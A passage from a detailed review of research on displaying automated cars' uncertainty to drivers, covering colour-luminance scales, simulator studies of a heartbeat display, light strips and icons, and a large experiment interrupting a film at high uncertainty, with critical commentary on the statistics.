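| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.213 + 0.715 = 0.928 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.213 |

The display becomes about 30% brighter from green to yellow, then loses more than three quarters of its brightness from yellow to red. A driver judging by brightness alone would put yellow at one end of the scale and green in the middle.

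On a bar that changes gradually from green through yellow to red, the golden yellow just past the middle (code 255, 218, 0) is almost exactly as bright as the green at the start. A driver going by brightness alone could not tell the lowest level of uncertainty from one more than halfway up the scale.

Replacing yellow with orange fixes the order, and ISO treats yellow and amber as the same signal. The table shows two corrected scales, one that darkens as uncertainty rises and one that brightens. The numbers in brackets are RGB (red, green, blue) values.

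| Uncertainty | Darkening scale | Luminance | Brightening scale | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green (0, 255, 0) | 0.715 | Dim green (0, 75, 0) | 0.050 |
| Medium | Orange (255, 140, 0) | 0.400 | Dim amber (150, 70, 0) | 0.109 |
| High | Red (255, 0, 0) | 0.213 | Red (255, 0, 0) | 0.213 |

Each step nearly halves the luminance on the darkening scale and roughly doubles it on the brightening scale.

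Whether the scale should darken or brighten as the car gets into difficulty depends on the background. Dark colours stand out on a pale screen, and most people in the sorting experiment took darker overlays as more urgent against a daytime road. On a black instrument panel, or on a strip of lamps at night, the brightest level stands out most. A brightening scale makes more sense there, because a darkening one would make the display fade just as the car got into difficulty.

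The brightening scale has a drawback for drivers with protanopia or protanomaly, who are among those it should help. Red looks darker to them than the formula predicts, because the formula describes typical colour vision. This makes the last step of the brightening scale smaller for them and that of the darkening scale larger. A designer who uses the brightening scale should therefore add another cue at the top level, such as a longer strip or a pulse.

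Brightness can only support hue. On the light strip, participants could barely identify one of the four brightness levels. Three widely spaced levels should be easier to identify, but that needs testing. Lamps also need their own measurements because their red, green and blue differ from those of a standard screen.

The blue-to-red scale from the light strip comes closer to a steady change. The table below shows the values the formula gives for the colour codes that Kunze and colleagues published. The last column shows their own figures for how different neighbouring colours look, on a standard measure of colour difference.

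| Level | Colour | Relative luminance | Difference from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 0.072 | 22.2 |
| 2 | Purple | 0.158 | 29.4 |
| 3 | Pink | 0.242 | 34.2 |
| 4 | Red | 0.213 | |

Brightness more than triples over the first three levels and then falls slightly. The colours are equally spaced on the colour wheel, but the visible difference between neighbours grows by half from the first step to the last. Participants identified pink least clearly, although it had the largest measured difference from red. The fall in brightness may have contributed to this result, but with 25 participants the result could equally be due to chance.

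### Green to red against other scales

It is fairly certain that hue can show an order, at least from blue to red. Work from Delft and a century of red stop lights support the claim that red looks urgent.

To test whether a green-to-red scale works better than others, an experimenter has to show people at least two complete scales under the same conditions. Kunze and colleagues tested only a blue-to-red scale in both their experiments. Colley and colleagues compared a blue-to-red line with a white one, and the Delft researchers compared plain red with plain blue.

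The closest to a direct test is Tak and Toet's 2014 experiment, in which people rated the traffic-light colours as the most logical set of three hues. This supports the green-to-red scale, but the ratings don't show whether a driver would respond sooner to yellow at the edge of view than to purple. Drivers with red-green colour deficiency might well do worse with this scale, even if others find it more logical.

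The main argument for green to red is therefore convention. It is a reasonable one, because a driver who first sees the display in fog has no chance to study a key. For a display that has to work without instruction, green or white, then amber, then red is a sensible default, as long as its brightness changes steadily and a second cue, such as size, also marks the levels. If carmakers can teach drivers the scale beforehand, blue to red is a serious alternative.

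The meanings of red and green also vary between countries. Share-price screens in mainland China show gains in red and losses in green, the opposite of the usual Western scheme. Drivers there still stop at red lights, and they will probably interpret the colours the same way inside a car, but this is a guess. Colley and colleagues recruited only US citizens, partly to keep cultural differences from affecting their results.

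Designers could test each colour of an uncertainty display with ISO's comprehension test for symbols. As Richardson and colleagues describe it, the test needs participants from at least three countries, preferably with different cultural backgrounds. Participants see the symbol with a short note on where it would appear, then say what it means and what they should do in response. In a safety-critical setting, at least 85% of the answers must be correct. Drivers' answers about what to do would show how many of them think a green light allows them to go to sleep.

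## Simulator experiments with and without an uncertainty display

Researchers test whether an uncertainty display changes what drivers do by installing one in a simulated car, letting the automation fail and comparing drivers who had the display with drivers who didn't. In the three main experiments, from 2013 and 2019, drivers with a display resumed driving sooner or kept a safer distance from the hazard. But a display behind the steering wheel also required extra effort from drivers, and no experiment has shown which feature of a display helped.

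Several of these experiments measure safety by time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 60 metres behind a stopped lorry and approaching at 20 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. If the driver swerves when 40 metres remain, the smallest time to collision is two seconds. A longer time to collision is safer, unlike reaction time, which is usually better when shorter.

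### A face and a row of bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested the simplest kind of display, a schematic face with an uncertain expression that appeared in the instrument cluster in unclear situations. One group of drivers had this display, and the other had no information about uncertainty. Both groups drove with a reliable and an unreliable version of the automation while doing other tasks.

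When the automation failed, drivers who had the face kept a longer time to collision. At least one later paper reports the opposite, but Beller and colleagues clearly state that the time increased. The drivers with the face also seemed more aware of the traffic situation and knew more about how the automation could fail. They still trusted the automation more and found it more acceptable.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, showed the car's level of ability with seven bars in the instrument cluster, one for each level. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency* (2019), drivers who saw the bars spent more time than the control group looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when needed.

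The face display raised drivers' trust and the bar display lowered it, but drivers performed better with either display than with none. Someone judging the displays by trust ratings alone would therefore have been wrong about one of them.

The face had only one level of warning, so the experiment with it couldn't test whether drivers would use several levels. The bars had seven levels, but an average over a whole drive doesn't show whether trust rose and fell with the level displayed.

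### A heartbeat in rising fog

*Automation Transparency* describes the most detailed comparison of driving with and without a display. Kunze and colleagues wanted to show several levels of uncertainty in a way people would understand without much teaching. They rejected a face because slight differences between expressions are hard to see. They chose to represent the car's uncertainty as a pulse because a person's heart beats faster under stress.

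The instrument cluster showed a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Visibility fell in equal steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90, and each step raised the rate by 30 beats a minute. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

Thirty-four people took part, half with the heartbeat display and half without. They rode for 20 minutes along a simulated British motorway at 70 mph while working on a visual search puzzle on a tablet. Both groups went through the same fog and were told beforehand that the automation could fail. It failed once, in thick fog near the end. A takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was overtaking on the right, so a driver who swerved without looking could hit it.

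During the drive, an experimenter repeatedly asked people how much they trusted the car at that moment, as a percentage. With the heartbeat display, trust fell by about 16 percentage points for each step down in visibility, or 48 points from the clearest air to the thickest fog. Without the display, trust barely changed as visibility fell.

The control group's result is surprising because those drivers could see the fog through the windscreen. They may have been too busy with the puzzle to look, or may not have known that fog affects a car's sensors. In either case, drivers learned something from the heartbeat they weren't working out for themselves.

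But the result doesn't quite prove that the heartbeat calibrated trust. The experimenters had explained what the heartbeat number meant, then asked people to rate their trust with another number, which measured nearly the same thing. Some people may have just converted one into the other. The match between trust and the car's real ability also depends on the heartbeat being accurate. The researchers ensured that it was by tying it to the fog and placing the failure where the fog was thickest.

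Measures of behaviour are harder to explain as politeness towards the experimenter. Kunze and colleagues compared the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, with the 40 seconds of clear weather before that. In the fog, drivers shown the heartbeat made about 13 more glances a minute at the road, the instruments or the heartbeat itself, and the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points. The control group's gaze didn't change significantly.

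The researchers also tested what drivers knew about the traffic around them. Midway through the drive, they froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked four questions. The scene was a copy of the later takeover without the stopped vehicle. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Question | With heartbeat (17 people) | Without (17 people) |
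|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 46 of 68 | 33 of 68 |

Kunze and colleagues report a significant difference between the totals (p = 0.037), but their test treats the 136 answers as coming from 136 different people. Someone who had just looked up would probably get several answers right at once, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The result still agrees with the gaze data.

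### Safer takeovers and more effort

At the takeover, the smallest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds with the heartbeat display and 1.64 seconds without it. At 70 mph, that difference equals about 35 metres of travel. Drivers with the display also swerved more gently, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.64 metres per second squared, compared with 2.45 without it.

Drivers who saw the heartbeat didn't react significantly sooner, though. They first touched the wheel or pedals after 2.09 seconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for drivers without it. This result doesn't confirm the faster takeovers found with the seven bars. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the puzzle kept both groups awake and therefore equally quick. If so, the heartbeat helped because drivers already knew where the other cars were and could choose a better manoeuvre in the same time.

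The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true gain could be tiny or twice the reported one. With 17 people in each group, a difference of less than about one second would not have been significant. Small experiments that reach significance therefore tend to overstate an effect.

The benefit came with more effort, which drivers rated at 5.5 out of 7 with the heartbeat and 3.7 without it. None of the other five workload ratings, including frustration, differed significantly. In interviews, people particularly disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat for changes. Before the takeover request, they spent 12% of their time looking at it when they could have been watching the road.

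They also solved fewer puzzles than the control group, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest. For a driver watching a film, this would mean missing parts of it to check that nothing was wrong, even on a clear road. The seven bars, by contrast, had apparently allowed drivers to look away for longer. The two experiments used different displays and tasks, so it isn't clear why their results disagree.

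The drivers' own hearts took no notice. Their pulse didn't follow the car's, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

All 34 participants experienced the fog levels in the same order, with the worst fog near the end. Kunze and colleagues chose this order because drivers become complacent after a long trouble-free ride, and a display should help most then. The comparison may therefore show the heartbeat display when it is most helpful. Cars can also run into trouble in the first minute, and for reasons less visible than fog.

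### Moving the signal to the edge of view

If the effort came from checking the heartbeat, a display that people notice without checking should reduce it and keep the benefit. Kunze tested this in a second experiment, also published in 2019, using the light strip developed from the earlier lamp tests.

Kunze had revised the design after the experts' review. Hue and length still changed together, but the strip now stayed off when uncertainty was very low, kept full red for the upper levels and pulsed at the highest. The seat vibrated when uncertainty reached that level.

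Twenty-four people used both the strip and the heartbeat, in separate 20-minute drives with one takeover each. Half used the strip first and half used the heartbeat first, to balance out any effect of practice. As before, they worked on the search puzzle and had seven seconds from the takeover request to a possible collision with a stopped vehicle.

| Measure | Heartbeat | Light strip and seat | Significant difference? |
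|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 31.8% | 45.1% | Yes |
| Time looking at the display, highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Time until drivers looked at the road after uncertainty first rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s | Yes |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s | Yes |
| Time to take over | 1.99 s | 1.25 s | No |
| Puzzles solved per minute, lowest uncertainty | 29.9 | 30.9 | No |
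| Effort (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 3.13 | Yes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.25 | 3.08 | Yes |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.58 | 2.50 | Yes |

The strip worked as a peripheral display should, since people hardly looked at it when uncertainty was highest and looked at the road instead. Only about half of the extra time they spent looking at the road came from not looking at the display. Most of the rest presumably came from the puzzle, which people put down sooner because they noticed the change sooner. A car at 70 mph travels about 160 metres in the five seconds between the two reactions.

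Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the strip. One said they would notice the light coming on but weren't sure they would notice the number change, so they had to keep looking at the heartbeat. Three preferred the heartbeat, mostly because drivers expect such information in the instrument cluster.

Trust fell by 17 to 19 percentage points with each increase in the level of uncertainty, and didn't differ significantly between the two displays. This repeats the first experiment's pattern in new participants, though the same team ran both experiments. The results also suggest that trust depends on people knowing the level of uncertainty, and that how they have to find it out affects their workload but not their trust.

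The safety benefit seems to have held in the second experiment, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in that experiment drove without a display. The heartbeat had done better than no display in the first experiment, and the strip did better than the heartbeat in the second. Since the heartbeat gave similar margins in both (2.77 and 2.50 seconds), it is reasonable to infer that the strip also does better than no display. This inference might not hold if the heartbeat had made drivers worse in the second experiment, for instance because comparing the two displays led them to neglect it. A third drive without any display would have settled this.

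Drivers no longer had to check the display on a clear road, so they were expected to solve more puzzles. They solved only one more a minute, a difference well within chance. Kunze suggests that the puzzle was too monotonous for the extra attention to help. People also looked at the strip most at the first level above "off", possibly because a light that has just come on is distracting. The distraction may fade as drivers get used to the light, but 20 minutes is too short to tell.

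### Why the results don't identify the best feature

Comparing drivers with and without a display can show that the display as a whole makes them safer, at least in the situation tested and with the instructions given. That is enough for a carmaker choosing between the heartbeat display and no display. But it doesn't show which features to keep, because each display changed several features at once.

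| Display | Where | What signalled uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Instrument cluster | A symbol appeared |
| Seven bars | Instrument cluster | The number of bars changed, and so did the length of the row |
| Heartbeat | Instrument cluster | The pulse sped up, the number rose and the screen flashed red |
| Light strip and seat | Centre console and seat | Hue, length and pulsing changed, and the seat vibrated |

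The red flash could have produced all of the heartbeat display's benefit. If drivers looked up at each flash, saw fog and stayed alert, the results would look much the same even if the pulse and the number added nothing. An experimenter could test this by giving a third group the flash alone.

The information about uncertainty may not itself have improved the takeovers. Drivers with the heartbeat looked up more often even in clear air, and any device that makes people look up regularly might help them take over. The best check would be a sham display, such as a heartbeat that changed at random times. If drivers with the sham did as well as those with the real display, a reminder to look at the road every minute might work too. The results for trust show that people took in the level of uncertainty, but not that this made the takeovers safer.

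The strip differed from the heartbeat in even more ways. It was nearer the tablet, used colour instead of digits, went dark when nothing was wrong and came with a vibrating seat. Kunze concedes that giving the heartbeat some of the same features would probably have improved its ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this combination of strip and vibration is better than this heartbeat display, but much weaker evidence that light strips are better than instrument clusters. It also doesn't show how well the strip would work without the vibration.

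There is a practical reason why nobody has taken these displays apart feature by feature. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The strip's advantage in time to collision was about 0.6 standard deviations, which would take 44 people per group. A feature responsible for half of that advantage would take about 180 per group, and there are at least four features to test. Testing the same people repeatedly would reduce the numbers, but drivers who have been through five emergencies in an afternoon are no longer surprised by the sixth.

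This is why the cheaper sorting and rating experiments are still useful. They can separate the effect of hue from that of size or pulse with a few dozen people, and a simulator can then test the finished display. But a feature that people sort well on a monitor may contribute nothing once an alarm sounds.

### One warning or two

In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested whether it helps to show steering uncertainty separately from uncertainty about braking and accelerating. Twenty drivers tried two versions of a display in the instrument cluster. One had a single icon for the whole car. The other had a steering wheel icon for steering and the usual adaptive cruise control symbol for speed. Each icon was blue when uncertainty was low, and turned red and shook when it rose.

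This time the drivers had no puzzle and were told to watch the road. The automation failed silently four seconds before a possible collision, so the drivers had to notice the failure themselves. In one drive, the lane markings faded and the car stopped steering at the start of a curve. In the other, the car failed to brake for a vehicle ahead on a straight, foggy road.

| Average smallest time to collision | One icon | Two icons |
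|---|---|---|
| Failure in a curve | 1.20 s | 1.39 s |
| Failure on a straight road | 2.25 s | 2.28 s |

The curve was clearly harder, but the number of icons had no significant effect on this measure, on reaction time or on how sharply people swerved. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the curve, the figures in Kunze's thesis are compatible with anything from a loss of half a second to a gain of about 1.1 seconds, as large as the gain from the heartbeat.

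The paper and the thesis differ on who benefited. In the paper, Kunze and colleagues report that the effect on takeovers depended on driving experience and that less experienced drivers gained most. The thesis, from July of the same year, covers the same experiment but reports no such result. There, experience had no significant effect on any of the three takeover measures, and Kunze doesn't test whether the benefit of two icons varied with experience, which is the test needed to support the claim. Kunze recommends examining the effect of experience in future work. Novices could plausibly gain more, since an experienced driver may already suspect the steering when the lane markings fade. But the experiment had only 20 drivers and the two analyses were different, so this idea still needs testing.

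Ten people preferred two icons, eight preferred one and two were undecided. Those who liked two said they understood the car better and knew where to look. Others called the detail unnecessary or said it increased their workload, and some feared that a warning about steering would make them take the wheel and forget the brake. The recordings don't support this fear, since drivers used both the wheel and the pedals in 14 of 20 takeovers with either display.

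These drivers were already watching the road, so the display could add little. Kunze points out that uncertainty information mainly helps by directing attention, so a longer drive with a film or a puzzle would be a fairer test. But the workload that people complained about would probably get worse in those conditions. Kunze moved the information onto the road in the augmented reality study to reduce that workload, since drivers wouldn't have to work out which place an icon referred to.

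In a later experiment in Austria, the subsystems of a Level 2 car had separate voices. The results also did not confirm that telling the subsystems apart improved trust calibration. People distinguished between them, but their trust in the car as a whole depended mainly on how they thought it drove. So far, the only evidence for separate warnings is that half of one small group preferred them.

### Light, sound and vibration

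The seat in Kunze's second experiment raises the question of whether an uncertainty display needs to be visual. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, recommend using light to show the car's changing reliability, and sound or vibration for takeover requests. But they tested only light, and based their views on the other senses on interviews and earlier research.

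The 20 participants did memory tasks on a tablet with a strip of 30 lamps above it. The strip faded between red for low reliability and green for high, and updated every second. About every 35 seconds, the car caught up with a slow vehicle and had to decide whether to overtake. It sometimes pulled out in front of oncoming traffic or waited for traffic that wasn't there, and the driver could correct these mistakes with the pedals.

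Every participant had the strip, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. In the main parts of the drive, the car got seven out of ten manoeuvres right whether the strip was in its redder or its greener range. The strip therefore didn't predict failures there, and drivers would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

The interviews are more informative. Fourteen of the 20 participants said they had trouble telling the shades apart, and described three states instead: green for all good, yellow for a possible failure and red for an urgent request to take over. This supports using a few distinct colours instead of a continuous scale. The researchers had meant red to show only low reliability, so its being read as a takeover request is another reason to keep it for the last level. Participants also said they had trusted the car more when the strip was in its "reddish range". This is hard to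 reconcile with their description of red, and Faltaous and colleagues don't explain it.

Some participants complained that the strip was hard to notice and that they might as well look at the road. Kunze's strip was in almost the same place and people noticed it quickly, so position alone doesn't determine whether drivers notice a display without looking directly at it. The most likely explanation is that Kunze's strip stayed dark and then changed in clear steps, helped by length, pulsing and vibration, while the other was always lit and drifting slightly.

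People contradicted themselves about which sense the signal should use. Many wanted a signal that wasn't visual, because they were already looking at the tablet and the road. But they also called light the least annoying option for a long journey. Both views are reasonable if they apply to different moments. A faint light is easy to tolerate for an hour, but a driver absorbed in a film is more likely to notice a buzz.

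Peintner and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison with a baseline in *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving*. In a virtual reality simulator, 34 people received information about the car's confidence through vision, sound or vibration. Compared with the baseline, sound and vibration improved trust, the experience of using the car and how safe people felt. The researchers don't report the same gains for the visual version. In critical situations, people also spent less time on their other task when the car communicated its confidence.

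This later work supports the idea that a driver whose eyes are busy benefits from a signal to another sense, and it comes from a different team than the work on the heartbeat and the vibrating seat. The drivers' reduced attention to the other task is better evidence than their higher trust, because drivers should pay less attention to other tasks when the car is having difficulty. However, Peintner and colleagues used critical traffic situations, where almost any interruption is welcome. They didn't test whether people would tolerate a seat that vibrated throughout an hour's drive in light mist.

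## A green-to-red animated display tested beside a film

Drivers in most of the simulator experiments worked on puzzles or memory tasks, which few people would choose to do on a motorway. Gerber and colleagues showed 215 people a film instead, with a green-to-red animated display right beside it. The display alone didn't reduce the time people spent watching the film, but interrupting the film when uncertainty was high reduced it by more than a minute and a half in a 14-minute drive. The study had over 50 people in each of four groups, making it several times larger than the experiments on the heartbeat display and the light strip.

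### Wings beside the screen

Participants sat in a real car in front of three large screens that wrapped around them. The researchers had filmed an ordinary trip from an Australian city centre, along a highway and into the suburbs. They had also recorded the steering wheel's angle, so the simulator's wheel turned by itself as the car seemed to follow the road.

A window playing 13 one-minute documentary films appeared over the road ahead, as it would in a head-up display. It took up about 10 degrees of the view, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length, and was slightly transparent so that lane markings showed through.

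Gerber and colleagues called their uncertainty display the Guardian Angel because its bars formed a pair of wings beside the film. As uncertainty rose, the bars turned from green through yellow to red and also changed in size, movement and direction. They lay 5 to 10 degrees from the centre of the film, so people could see them without looking away from it. The paper doesn't specify the bars' speed or direction at each level of uncertainty, but the researchers published a video of the display. *Eye-Gaze Analysis of HUD Interventions for Conditional Automation to Increase Situation Awareness* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2021) had already presented the designs and the simulator study, so the experiment was done by 2021, although this paper was published in 2024.

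The researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

| Group | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | The film |
| Display only | 52 | The film with the Guardian Angel beside it |
| Interruption | 54 | The film, replaced by the words "check environment" when uncertainty was high |
| Display with interruption | 54 | The film, the Guardian Angel and the interruptions |

The soundtrack continued during an interruption, and the picture came back by itself when uncertainty fell.

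These designs follow McFarlane's 2002 classification of interruptions. With the bars alone, the viewer decides whether to stop watching, which McFarlane calls a negotiated interruption. Removing the picture without warning is an immediate interruption. Changing the bars before removing the picture is a mediated interruption, because the system still controls the interruption but announces it first. Gerber and colleagues left out McFarlane's remaining type, the scheduled interruption, because it comes at regular times and wouldn't depend on uncertainty.

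Researchers had already used interruptions to bring drivers' attention back to the road in manual driving. Köhn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *Improving take-over quality in automated driving by interrupting non-driving tasks*, asked whether the same method would help in an automated car. UN Regulation 157 already requires the car to interrupt a film at a takeover request, and interrupting it at high uncertainty would do this earlier. The rule may not cover every future car, because a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

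Participants also watched the road for round green signs with a white X, which the researchers had added to the driving video, and pressed a button whenever they noticed one. They knew they would have to answer questions about the documentaries afterwards, but the researchers told them to give the signs priority.

### An uncertainty signal from 18 experts

A person had driven the car in the video, so there was no automated system whose confidence the bars could show. Gerber and colleagues instead used ratings from 18 experts in fields such as computer science, psychology and road safety. The experts watched the drive and turned a mouse wheel to rate it continuously from 0 (stable) to 9 (unstable), while software recorded their ratings ten times a second.

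The researchers put the ratings on a common scale, averaged them and cut off the extremes at both ends. Waiting at a red light scored near the bottom and merging across several lanes near the top. They chose a single threshold, 0.555, above which the film stopped, producing several interruptions of different lengths. A lower threshold would have stopped the film more often, and people might have reacted differently.

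The 18 experts each chose one of four perspectives for their ratings: the stability of the driving environment (five experts), human decision making (five), the car's perception (four) or the car's decision making (four). Only eight therefore judged the car. The choice of perspective matters when a situation is hard for a person and easy for a car, or the reverse. For instance, the drive included an underpass with blinding light, which might affect a camera more than a person who drives there every week. An average across all four perspectives is closer to a measure of how demanding the traffic looked than of how likely an automated car was to fail.

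The experts' ratings were a reasonable substitute for the car's own uncertainty in an experiment about gaze, because participants only needed to believe that the bars showed that uncertainty. But the ratings limited what participants could learn from the bars, because the experts had rated what was visible in the video and participants could have seen most of it by looking up. The researchers had also recruited people who knew these roads, and someone who already expects a difficult merge has less need of a red bar to warn them.

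### How long people watched the film

An eye tracker recorded where people looked, 30 times a second. Technical faults spoiled the recordings of six people, leaving 209. The table shows the average number of seconds each group spent looking at the film window. Gerber and colleagues report the totals and the figures for low and medium uncertainty. Subtracting the low and medium figures from the totals gives the figures for high uncertainty.

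| Group | Whole drive | Low and medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 473 | 430 | 44 |
| Display only | 512 | 465 | 46 |
| Interruption | 376 | 352 | 25 |
| Display with interruption | 355 | 332 | 23 |

Both groups with interruptions looked at the film window for significantly less time than the baseline and display-only groups. The display-only group looked at it for 39 seconds longer than the baseline group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.64), with a confidence interval from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. The display alone could therefore have reduced viewing slightly or increased it by about two minutes, but it is unlikely to have reduced it by as much as the interruptions appeared to.

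The time people spent looking at the film varied widely, from less than two seconds to nearly 12 minutes in the interruption group. With that much variation, a study would need about 310 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 39 seconds, by the same rule of thumb used for the light strip.

The figures for high uncertainty show no sign that people responded to red. Those periods accounted for about 9% of film viewing both with and without the bars. If people had looked up when the bars turned red, that share would have been lower with the bars. This is a more direct check on whether people acted on the bars, but the published figures don't allow a significance test.

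Interruptions, by contrast, led people to keep looking up from the film even after its picture came back. The interruption group watched for 97 seconds less than the baseline group, and 78 of those seconds came from periods of low and medium uncertainty, when the film was playing.

People in the two interruption groups were about four years older on average than those in the other two. Age probably doesn't explain much of the result, because Gerber and colleagues saw similar gaze patterns in all four groups at the start of the drive.

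### What the heatmaps add

Gaze totals don't show when people looked up, so the researchers turned each group's gaze into a moving heatmap, a coloured cloud over the road that is "hotter" where more people are looking. They put the four groups' heatmaps side by side in one video, and Gerber watched it repeatedly in slow motion and noted the differences.

After an interruption, people in both interruption groups kept glancing at the road in a shared rhythm. Gerber and colleagues call these glances monitoring echoes. The echoes were clearest on the highway, where interruptions were rare, and seemed stronger in the group that also had the bars.

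The "check environment" message may have reminded people of their duty to stay ready. The researchers also suggest that people glanced up at natural breaks in the film, such as the end of a sentence or scene, since everyone saw the same film at the same points in the drive. Breaks alone can't have caused the rhythm, because the baseline group watched the same scenes without developing it. But the breaks might explain why people looked up together once the interruptions had got them into the habit.

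The display-only group seemed to watch the film longer and look later at other vehicles, signs and bends. As the car merged onto the highway, the group with both the bars and interruptions looked away from the film first, while the display-only group was still looking at it a second later. Near the end of the drive, a pedestrian appeared about to cross a suburban road without checking for traffic. Gerber and colleagues describe the display-only group's response as obviously late.

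This observation is worrying, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured delay. The bars and messages were visible in the heatmap video, so Gerber could tell the groups apart, and could pick examples from 14 minutes of driving. The paper gives no reaction times for the pedestrian. A much better test would compare how soon participants in each group first looked at the pedestrian.

The abstract of the paper by Gerber and colleagues nevertheless says that adding the display without interruptions had negative effects. Seeing Machines, which made the eye tracker and employed two of the paper's authors, repeats this in a summary of the study and adds that the display appeared to distract drivers. The measured gaze times show no detectable benefit from the bars, but they don't establish either claim. The evidence of harm comes from one researcher's reading of the heatmaps.

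### Why red bars might not make people look up

Gerber and colleagues think people took the bars alone as a suggestion, which is easy to ignore during an entertaining film. Having to decide whether to stop watching may also have been a burden. When interruptions followed, the bars became a warning that the film was about to disappear, and people could prepare to look at the road.

The results from the display-only condition fit the idea that people ignored a suggestion, but the idea of a useful warning has less support. People with both bars and interruptions watched the film for only 22 seconds less than people with interruptions alone, and this difference was far from significant (p = 0.90). During high uncertainty, the difference was two seconds.

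The explanation also requires the bars to have different effects with and without interruptions. With the bars, viewing time was 39 seconds longer when there were no interruptions and 22 seconds shorter when there were, so the two effects differed by 61 seconds. Gerber and colleagues don't report a test of that difference. The published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.2, so the apparent reversal could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both conditions, the bars changed viewing time by only eight seconds.

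Another possibility is that the bars held people's gaze. Moving graphics attract attention, and these were next to the film, so a person who noticed them would look towards the film window rather than at a mirror or the edge of the road. If so, film viewing should have increased most when uncertainty was high and the bars were most conspicuous. During high uncertainty, viewing was 6% higher than in the baseline group, compared with 8% higher the rest of the time, which doesn't support the idea. However, Gerber found that the group's gaze narrowed more often at high uncertainty. The paper doesn't report how long people looked at the bars, which would help settle the matter.

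Green may also have reassured people that they could keep watching the film, and the display was green or yellow for most of the drive. Such reassurance should make people watch more of the film on green and less on red, but the share of viewing at high uncertainty was the same with and without the bars. Even if green reassured people, red doesn't seem to have worried them. A display that stayed dark at low uncertainty but was otherwise the same would test whether green reassures people.

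The experiment gave people little reason to act on the bars. Their tasks were to find signs and remember documentaries, and the bars helped with neither. The car also got through every red period without a takeover, so ignoring the bars had no bad consequences. With interruptions, red did predict the loss of the picture, which mattered to viewers.

This explanation seems at least as plausible as a difference between suggestions and warnings, and it leads to a different prediction, that people might learn to respect red bars without any interruptions if the bars sometimes led to a takeover request. The heartbeat display did make drivers look up, but in an experiment where they had been told that the automation could fail and repeatedly had to say how much they trusted it.

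Gerber and colleagues recorded skin conductance and heart activity to measure arousal, but the 2024 paper reports neither. A rise in arousal when the bars turned red would suggest that people noticed the change but kept watching the film. If arousal stayed flat, people may not have noticed the change, and designers would have to make it easier to notice before trying to persuade people to respond to it.

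As with the heartbeat display, a reminder to look up might have worked as well as the information about uncertainty. A group interrupted on a schedule, say every two minutes, would have shown whether the timing mattered. If it didn't, a timer could prompt drivers equally well without an estimate of the car's confidence.

### What the interruptions cost the viewer

Gerber and colleagues found no significant loss of usability or of memory for the documentaries, so they advise designers not to be afraid to interrupt a driver's film.

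Participants rated usability on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored out of 100. The median was 55.7 in the baseline and interruption groups and 56.4 in the two groups with bars (p = 0.67). The statements concerned the automated driving system as a whole, so someone who disliked the interruptions but liked being driven could still give it a good rating.

There may also be a problem with the scoring. Half the statements on this scale are favourable and half are unfavourable, and researchers normally reverse the answers to the unfavourable ones before adding up the score. With seven possible answers to each statement, as here, the usual method can't produce a median of 55.7 or 56.4. Those figures correspond to 39 and 39.5 points out of 70, as if the researchers had simply added the ten answers and divided by the maximum. Without the reversal, participants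 who loved a design and participants who hated it would both score about 40 out of 70, so the scores couldn't show which design was better liked. The paper doesn't make clear whether the answers were reversed. Lukewarm participants would produce the same medians even with the reversal, so researchers would need to check the original answers before relying on this result.

The memory test was probably too easy to reveal a small drop in recall. It had 13 multiple-choice questions, one for each documentary, and the median number of wrong answers was one in the baseline group and two in each of the others (p = 0.14). People could also hear the documentaries throughout the interruptions. A drama or a football match, where missing the picture matters more, might have given a different result. The test also didn't measure whether people enjoyed watching with interruptions.

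The groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the green signs they noticed or how quickly they pressed the button. However, the paper prints the same test result for both measures (H = 5.246, p = 0.155), so one of them is probably a copying error. The usability analysis also includes 54 people in the display-only group, although the researchers had assigned only 52 to it.

The main finding was that people with interruptions spent much less time looking at the film, but they didn't detect significantly more signs beside the road. If the result for the signs is right, looking at the road more doesn't guarantee seeing more on it. People may have been able to spot signs from the corner of an eye, or the extra glances may have gone elsewhere. Gerber and colleagues point out that the signs were there to create competition for attention, not to measure how well people understood the traffic.

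### Why the study can't rank hue, size, movement and direction

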